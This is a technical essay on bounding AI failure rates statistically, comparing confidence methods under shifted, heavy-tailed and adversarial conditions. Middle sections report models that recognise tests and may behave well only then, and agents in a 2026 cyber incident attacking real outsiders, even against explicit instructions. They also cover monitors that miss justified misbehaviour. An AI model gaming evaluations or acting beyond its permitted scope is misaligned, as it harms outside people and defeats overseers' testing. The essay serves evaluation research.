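| Simulation | Invalid Clopper–Pearson bounds | Invalid bounds from their method | Average size of their bounds, by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, correct inputs | 0% | 5% | 1.1% to 36% |
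| Inaccurate model, correct inputs | 22.5% | 0% | 1.8% to 36% |
| Accurate model, biased inputs | 67.5% | 0% | 13% to 93% |
| Inaccurate model, biased inputs | 67.5% | 0% | 14% to 93% |

The Clopper–Pearson bounds used only simulated runs, and biased inputs made two-thirds of them too low even when the model was perfect. On one problem, the bound was 0.60% in all five repetitions, which is what the formula gives for about 500 runs without a failure, so the testers could not have detected the problem from those results.

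The new method avoids that error, but its bounds with biased inputs were 13 to 93 times the true rate. Reeb and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are usually too large for safety-relevant applications, and suggest using them as a check before expensive real-world trials.

Their theorem also requires the recorded measurements to cover every input that can reach each component. The method only reweights existing measurements, so it misses failures from an unmeasured input that an attacker finds, just as an ordinary test misses the set R. In the experiments, the researchers also assumed that outputs become steadily less likely beyond the failure limit. This assumption tightens the bound but rules out the possibility of a cluster of extreme failures.

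### Conformal methods for changed inputs

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the next case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Weighted conformal prediction does not need this assumption if the tester knows how the inputs have changed. Each case, including the new one, gets the weight D(x)/T(x). The tester adds up the calibration cases' weights in order of score, smallest first, until the total reaches a share 1 − α of all the weights, including the new case's. The score at that point is the limit. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary method.

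Suppose an agent's calibration set has 900 short tasks and 100 long ones, but customers send equal numbers of each. To match the customers' mix, each short task gets a weight of 0.56 and each long one a weight of 5. The 100 long tasks then count as much in total as the 900 short ones, and the whole set gives about as much information as 360 tasks drawn from the customers' mix.

The number of calibration cases needed rises quickly for inputs that the tests rarely included. A new input that is 50 times as likely in deployment as in testing has a weight of 50, while the calibration weights average about 1. For a finite limit at α = 5%, the new input's weight can be at most 5% of the total weight, so the tester needs about 950 calibration cases instead of 19. If the input could never have occurred in testing, its weight is infinite, and so is the limit. The method therefore gives a useless limit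 for such an attack rather than a misleading one, but only if the tester knows the true weights. A tester who wrongly assigns the attacker's input a weight of 1 gets an ordinary-looking limit with no guarantee behind it. The method also assumes that a given input produces scores in the same way in deployment as in testing.

Adaptive conformal inference requires no knowledge of how the inputs change. It adjusts the limit after every result. Take a guardrail that blocks responses with high risk scores, and suppose its operator will accept harmful responses getting through in 1% of cases. The guardrail works with a current allowance a, which starts at 1%. After each response,

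new a = old a + 0.005 × (0.01 − m),

where m is 1 if a harmful response got through and 0 if not. A miss therefore lowers the allowance by about half a percentage point, and any other result raises it by 0.005 points. A lower allowance means a stricter cut-off, and when the allowance reaches zero or less, the guardrail blocks everything.

Since nothing gets through at that point, the allowance can never fall below −0.495%. Adding up all the updates then shows that the number of misses in N responses is less than

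0.01N + 3.

Out of 10,000 responses, at most 102 harmful ones get through. This bound holds wherever the responses come from, even if an attacker chooses all of them.

However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. An attacker could get three harmful responses through at the start, and the guardrail would then block roughly the next 100 responses, including harmless ones. If one of those three was catastrophic, the adjustment came too late, yet the average can still end up close to 1%. The operator also has to find out about every miss, because a harmful response that nobody notices counts as m = 0 and makes the guardrail slightly more permissive.

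### When the model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test causes the same problem as an attacker. If it also correctly identifies real use, the tests it recognises provide no evidence about real use, because it would pass them anyway. Suppose it recognises 96% of 3,000 tests. Only the other 120 count, and if it passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 usable tests would give.

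The ratio limit gives the same answer. Inputs that the model doesn't recognise as tests make up 4% of the testing but all of real use, so they are 25 times as common in real use, and 25 × 0.1% is 2.5%.

| Share of 3,000 tests recognised | Tests that count | Upper bound for real use | Clean tests needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 6,000 |
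| 90% | 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% | 75,000 |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% | 300,000 |

If a model recognises every test, no number of tests can bound its failure rate in deployment. The same is true if it misbehaves only after a signal that no test contains, such as a date after its release, even if it doesn't recognise the tests.

These figures illustrate a worst case. A model that suspects a test may still act exactly as it would have otherwise, and then all 3,000 tests count. But testers often judge recognition from the model's written reasoning, which may not mention it. If the model recognised half of the 120 remaining tests without saying so, the bound would be 4.9%.

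*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. The 96% measures how often the model suspected it was being evaluated, not whether it changed its behaviour.

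Anthropic's own measure is closer to what a bound requires. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its audits and scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. If 43% of 3,000 clean tests didn't count, the bound would rise only to 0.18%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour, so nobody can tell whether 0.18% is too high or too low.

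An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The 29%, 43% and 96% figures come from different tests with different definitions, so they do not form a trend.

### What the 2026 incident replay counted

The clearest evidence on whether test recognition matters comes from an accident. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. The exact 95% upper bound on its per-prompt failure probability is therefore 34%, but all 43 runs used the same challenge,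 so the bound gives little information about other tasks.

UK AISI investigated further and published its findings in October (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated challenges, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

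| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
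| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every scenario to resemble the incident. The main text gives no confidence bounds, but a reader can calculate them for the two models with no attempts. Treating every run as independent gives bounds of 1.0% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5. But the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios, so it is safer to count scenarios, which gives a bound of 3.0% for both models.

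Two equal bounds can deserve different amounts of trust. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met an obstacle, so it might well fail in an easier environment. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs reached the text length limit before finishing. Opus 5, one of the tested models, both ran the simulations and classified the results, so any classification errors it made affect the whole table.

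The models' ability to recognise tests also complicates the comparison. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 2% of its runs, but identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. Suppose Opus 5.5 had recognised 90 of the 100 scenarios and behaved well for that reason. Only ten scenarios without an attack would remain as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test would be 26%.

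In a separate experiment that replayed the original incident, the researchers read individual transcripts and judged that awareness of an alignment evaluation generally led models not to attack. Suspecting a simulation does not reliably have this effect. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated and attempted delivery in 32%, so it did both in at least 21%. A model that thinks nobody real can get hurt may behave worse than it would if it believed the situation was real, in which case the test overstates the risk. Models also suspect simulations during real work, where they may be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a simulation-awareness rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal traffic.

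The replay also shows that a question-and-answer test can reveal little about how an agent acts during a task. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, the model generally said, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person, but it still continued in every run. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs, which gives an upper bound of 28%. A tester who only asked questions could have recorded many correct answers and obtained a very low bound, but that bound would apply only to a distribution without long tasks.

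### Counts without a clear denominator

Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows how much a failure rate depends on which uses are counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed its models could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents, which gives an upper bound of about one in 18,000 under the exact formula. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found those three and one more, which lowers the bound to about one in 53 million.

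The second figure is lower because the wider scan included huge numbers of transcripts from other kinds of work, many of which gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone, not because the models had become 3,000 times safer. Neither figure is a proper bound, because the transcripts were not independent draws from a stated distribution, all four incidents came from tests by the same outside partner, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged. As with any judge, the count leaves out any incidents the reviewer missed.

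Missed failures may be most common where a model's reasoning leads it to treat its actions as acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one incident, because the model's reasoning justified what it did. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A detection rate measured on last year's failures may therefore be too high for this year's.

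Computing a bound from a failure percentage also requires the number of test scenarios. Suppose a developer reports only that its model broke out of a closed test environment in 3% of scenarios. Three scenarios out of 100 would give an upper bound of 7.6%, and 30 out of 1,000 would give about 4%.

Even a count of zero can be hard to interpret. In tests by UK AISI, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But the institute tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that awareness of being tested had changed the models' behaviour.

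### A low risk for a different reason

Overall assessments of risk rest on arguments as well as counts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims in words. Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". Four claims support the last of these, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Their combined strength depends on whether one mistake could undermine several of them at once, as when backup versions of software fail together. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

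In October, METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

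Arguing that a model has limited capabilities avoids part of the problem of models recognising tests. If a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even by trying, it matters much less how often it would try, and good behaviour in a test can't mislead anyone about whether it could succeed. The limit works like the cap on losses in the invoice example. But a model could hide abilities as well as intentions, so the argument depends heavily on Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities. The argument also weakens as models become more capable, while a measured failure rate could in principle stay low.

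### Thresholds without a failure rate

An upper bound on the failure rate certifies a system only if someone has set a threshold that the bound must fall below. Civil aviation has a numerical threshold for catastrophic failures, but no major AI law or frontier developer's framework appears to set a maximum failure rate of this kind.

The numbers in AI law mostly measure things other than the probability of failure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For high-risk systems, it requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but gives no figure. California's frontier AI law of 2025 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It describes the risk as "foreseeable and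 material" but sets no probability.

Company frameworks leave similar room for judgement. When a threshold depends on wording, careful readers of the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next biological-weapons threshold, but asks what higher test result would have counted as reaching it. He disagrees with Anthropic's decision on a threshold for automated AI research. METR, which had extensive access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

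A numerical threshold would settle some of those disagreements and create others. Suppose a regulator allowed one unauthorised action per 10,000 agent runs, at 95% confidence. A developer would need about 30,000 runs with no unauthorised actions, which is feasible. The developer would also have a strong reason to choose easy tasks, so the regulator would have to specify the distribution of tasks. It would also have to decide how to treat runs that the model recognised as tests. If those runs didn't count, and the model recognised 96% of all runs, the developer would need about 750,000 runs to meet the same threshold.

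## One test record and one loss distribution under every method

A regulator that sets a numerical threshold must also decide which bound has to fall below it. From the same test record, the methods described so far can give upper bounds that differ by a factor of 40, even though all are valid at 95% confidence.

### 3,000 tests without a failure

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests, labels every output correctly and finds no failures. The table shows each method's 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and how many tests without a failure it needs for a bound of 0.1%.

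| Method | Upper bound from 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| Hoeffding, relative entropy | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| Betting | 0.10% | about 3,070 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.29% | 8,609 |
| Cantelli, binomial variance | 0.63% | 18,981 |
| Chebyshev, binomial variance | 0.66% | 19,980 |
| Hoeffding, simplified | 2.2% | about 1.5 million |
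| Cantelli, worst-case variance | 4.0% | 4.75 million |

Most of the looser bounds come from weaker limits on the chance of a clean record. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the true chance of 3,000 clean tests is about one in 3.4 million. Cantelli's inequality with the binomial variance gives an upper limit of 6.2% on that chance, and simplified Hoeffding gives 86%, so neither can rule out a failure rate of 0.5%. The relative-entropy form matches the exact bound, as it did for AdvBench.

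Always placing the largest allowed bet would also match the exact bound on this record. The version in the table, from Bates and colleagues, starts with small bets and increases them as clean results accumulate, so its bound is 0.102% instead of 0.100%. Empirical Bernstein is looser because of its last term, but it is still much tighter than simplified Hoeffding. Kotte gives an exact condition for when empirical Bernstein is the tighter of the two. With the formulas used here, it is tighter until about 19% of the 3,000 tests fail.

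Cantelli's inequality gives a tighter bound than simplified Hoeffding because it uses a smaller variance. At a failure rate of 0.63%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, and Cantelli's bound lies 4.4 standard deviations above zero. Simplified Hoeffding's bound lies only 2.4 standard deviations above zero, but it uses the largest standard deviation the observed rate could have, 0.91 points. If Cantelli's inequality also used 0.91 points, its bound would rise to 4.0%, and simplified Hoeffding would be tighter.

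The order of the bounds also depends on the confidence level. At 99%, simplified Hoeffding gives 2.8%, which is tighter than the 3.2% from Cantelli's inequality with the binomial variance.

Simplified Hoeffding never gives a tighter bound than the exact method, however many tests fail. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval.

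Cantelli's inequality is more useful when the tests are correlated, because its variance term can include the design effect. With 3,000 tests, a correlation of just 0.001 between every pair makes the variance four times as large and raises Cantelli's bound from 0.63% to 2.5%. The exact formula would still give 0.10%, but that bound would no longer be guaranteed to hold.

Computing all eight bounds does not add evidence. Kaur points out that relabelling, aggregating or reformatting results cannot make them more informative about whether a system is safe.

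Conformal prediction gives a smaller number, 1/3,001 or about 0.03%, but this is the averaged guarantee about the next run, not an upper bound on the failure rate. If exactly one run in a sequence of 3,001 fails, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the chance of 3,000 clean results followed by a failure is 1/3,001. For independent tests, that chance is never above about 0.012%, whatever the failure rate.

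The high-confidence form of conformal prediction does bound the failure rate, again at 0.10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also state a simpler exponential version of that guarantee, which would give 2.3% here, about as loose as the simplified Hoeffding bound.

Extreme-value theory gives no bound, because pass/fail results have no tail to extrapolate. Even with 1,000 scored prompts, Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 were off by an average factor of 16 to 29.

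### A large loss that the tests usually miss

Suppose each use of a system causes a loss of 1, except that one use in 100,000 causes a loss of 10 million. The mean loss is about 101, and the rare event accounts for 100 of it. In 97% of runs of 3,000 tests, the large loss never occurs and the record consists of 3,000 losses of 1. The table shows each method's 95% upper bound on the mean loss for that record.

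| Method | Upper bound on the mean loss | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev or Cantelli, estimated variance | 1 (false) | Nothing beyond the record |
| Normal approximation | 1 (false) | Nothing beyond the record |
| Cantelli, true variance | 2,500 | The variance, about 1 billion |
| Exact binomial rate times maximum loss | 10,000 | The maximum loss |
| Hoeffding, relative entropy | 10,000 | The maximum loss |
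| Betting | 10,200 | The maximum loss |
| Empirical Bernstein | 28,700 | The maximum loss |
| Hoeffding, simplified | 223,000 | The maximum loss |

The first two methods give a bound below the true mean in 97% of tests, when they should do so in at most 5%. The other methods' bounds hold, but they are 25 to 2,200 times the mean.

Any valid method that uses only the maximum loss must report about 10,000 for this record. If the large loss had a probability just under 0.1%, the mean would be nearly 10,000, and the tests would still miss the loss slightly more than 5% of the time. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) offers a more general bound for losses with a known range, but it reduces to Clopper–Pearson when only two losses are possible.

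The last five bounds all depend on the assumed maximum loss being correct. A tester who wrongly assumed that no loss could exceed 1,000 would get a bound of 2 from the exact method, and that bound would also be false.

Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, call this situation, in which very rare losses contribute nearly all of the variance, a variance gap. They measure the gap with an effective sample size, which is the number of tests multiplied by roughly the share of the variance likely to show up in a sample of that size. Here the ordinary losses contribute one part in 100,000 of the variance, so 3,000 tests have an effective sample size of 0.03. At about 300,000 tests, when the record should contain around three large losses, the effective sample size jumps to the full number of tests. With exactly three large losses in 300,000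 tests, the exact method would give a bound of about 260.

Their method gives a valid interval even when the variance is unknown, but the tester has to supply a minimum for that share. A higher minimum would give a much shorter interval, but they prove that no method can use the data to establish that a higher minimum is safe and still keep its guarantee.

Some methods designed for heavy tails also fail on this record. Bates and colleagues recommend the Pinelis–Utev inequality for heavy-tailed losses with no maximum. It uses the coefficient of variation, which they estimated from the sample in their simulations. The resulting bounds were valid for the heavy-tailed distributions they tried, while the normal approximation was badly wrong. But for 3,000 identical losses, the estimated coefficient is zero, and the inequality gives a bound of 1.05. With the true coefficient, it gives a finite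 bound only when the test has at least about 294,000 runs.

Bootstrap bounds have the same weakness. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes rules for approving business agents, bounds the average loss in the worst share of runs by repeatedly resampling the test results. For the worst 1% of runs, the true average loss here is about 10,000. Every resample of the record contains only losses of 1, so the bootstrap bound is 1.

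*READY or Not* recommends reporting how many observations fall in the tail, and concluding that the evidence is insufficient if they can't support a precise bound. This is sensible but would not help here, because the worst 1% of the record contains 30 losses, all equal to 1, and the bound looks precise.

Using early results to decide where to test next can make the problem worse. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that gives extra tests to the situations that contribute most to uncertainty about the worst outcomes. The paper acknowledges that a short pilot can miss a rare, serious outcome in one of these situations, and the method then gives that situation too few further tests.

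Occasionally the tests catch the large loss. If it appears once in 3,000 tests, the sample mean jumps to about 3,300, which is 33 times the true mean. Hammouda and colleagues warn that removing such observations changes the quantity being estimated. A tester who discarded the large loss as an outlier would be estimating the mean without it, which is 1.

Conformal prediction also gives a limit of 1 for the record of identical losses, but this limit applies to the next loss, not the mean. The high-confidence version correctly limits the share of losses above 1 to 0.10% (the true share is 0.001%), but it does not limit how large those losses can be.

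An extreme-value fit fails when all the losses are equal, because estimating a tail requires some spread in the data. More realistic data could be more misleading. If the ordinary losses followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the fitted curve would put the one-in-100,000 loss at about 12, when the true value is 10 million.

*A More Robust t-Test* (2020) describes two assumptions that get around the Bahadur–Savage theorem: that the tails roughly follow a generalized Pareto law, or that the data have known limits. The first assumption is false here, at least over the range a tester could observe. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checking the fit against criteria fixed in advance, but this check would not reveal the missing event.

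*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems by their consequences, recommends giving a figure for tail losses only when the loss distribution is defensible, and otherwise reporting bounds and stress scenarios. For this record, a tester could report that at most 0.10% of uses cause a loss above 1, and separately describe what a loss of 10 million would involve. This pair of statements is more informative than a mean of 1 and easier to interpret than a bound of 223,000.

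### How each method can fail

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that alignment research must bound outcomes that are "fat-tailed, sparsely sampled, and partly adversarial". The two records cover the first two conditions. Changing the formula does little under adversarial conditions, because an attacker can use inputs that the tests never included. Combining different evaluations may not help either if the model recognises tests. Kaur argues that if such a model adopts a single policy for all the evaluations, their combined results can reveal no more than that policy does.

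The table below compares the methods under all three conditions. Its looseness figures come from the record of 3,000 clean tests, except those for the last three methods.

| Method | Main assumptions | Looseness | Heavy tails | Failures chosen by an attacker | How an error appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | Independent pass/fail tests with a constant failure rate | Tightest possible after a clean record | Bound on the rate holds but ignores severity | Holds only if testers sample at random after the attacker has placed the failures | Falsely low if tests are dependent or inputs change |
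| Hoeffding, simplified | Independent losses with a known maximum | 22 times the exact bound | Valid, but grows with the maximum | Same as exact binomial | Usually wide; falsely low if the maximum is wrong |
| Hoeffding, relative entropy | Same as simplified Hoeffding | Exact after a clean record, looser after failures | Valid, but grows with the maximum | Same as exact binomial | Wide when losses vary little; falsely low if the maximum is wrong |
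| Empirical Bernstein | Same as simplified Hoeffding | 2.9 times the exact bound | Valid, but grows with the maximum | Same as exact binomial | Wide in small samples; falsely low if the maximum is wrong |
| Betting | Known maximum; average loss stays fixed whatever the earlier results | 1.02 times the exact bound | Valid, but grows with the maximum | Also allows an attacker to adapt to earlier results without changing the average | Wide if the bets are poor; falsely low if the average later rises |
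| Chebyshev or Cantelli, correct variance | Known variance, or a formula for it | 6 to 7 times the exact bound | Valid if the variance is finite, but often very wide | Fails if the attacker changes the mean or variance | Usually wide |
| Chebyshev or Cantelli, estimated variance | Sample variance close to the true one | Can look extremely tight | Fails when the sample misses the large losses | Attacker can hide large losses in rare inputs | Falsely low |
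| Conformal prediction | Exchangeable scores | Cannot cover events rarer than 1/(n + 1) | Limit holds, but losses can exceed it by any amount | Needs known weights for changed inputs, or feedback after every result | Infinite limit with too few scores; falsely low if inputs change |
| Extreme-value theory | Tail follows the fitted shape | Gives a forecast, often wrong by a factor of ten or more | Can handle a smooth tail but not an isolated large loss | Misses hidden groups of failing inputs | Too high or too low; falsely low if a group is missing |
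| Importance sampling | Riskier variant produces every important kind of failure | Very tight if the variant is good | A few huge weights can invalidate the interval | Misses failures that the variant rarely produces | Falsely low; wider once the tester caps the weights |
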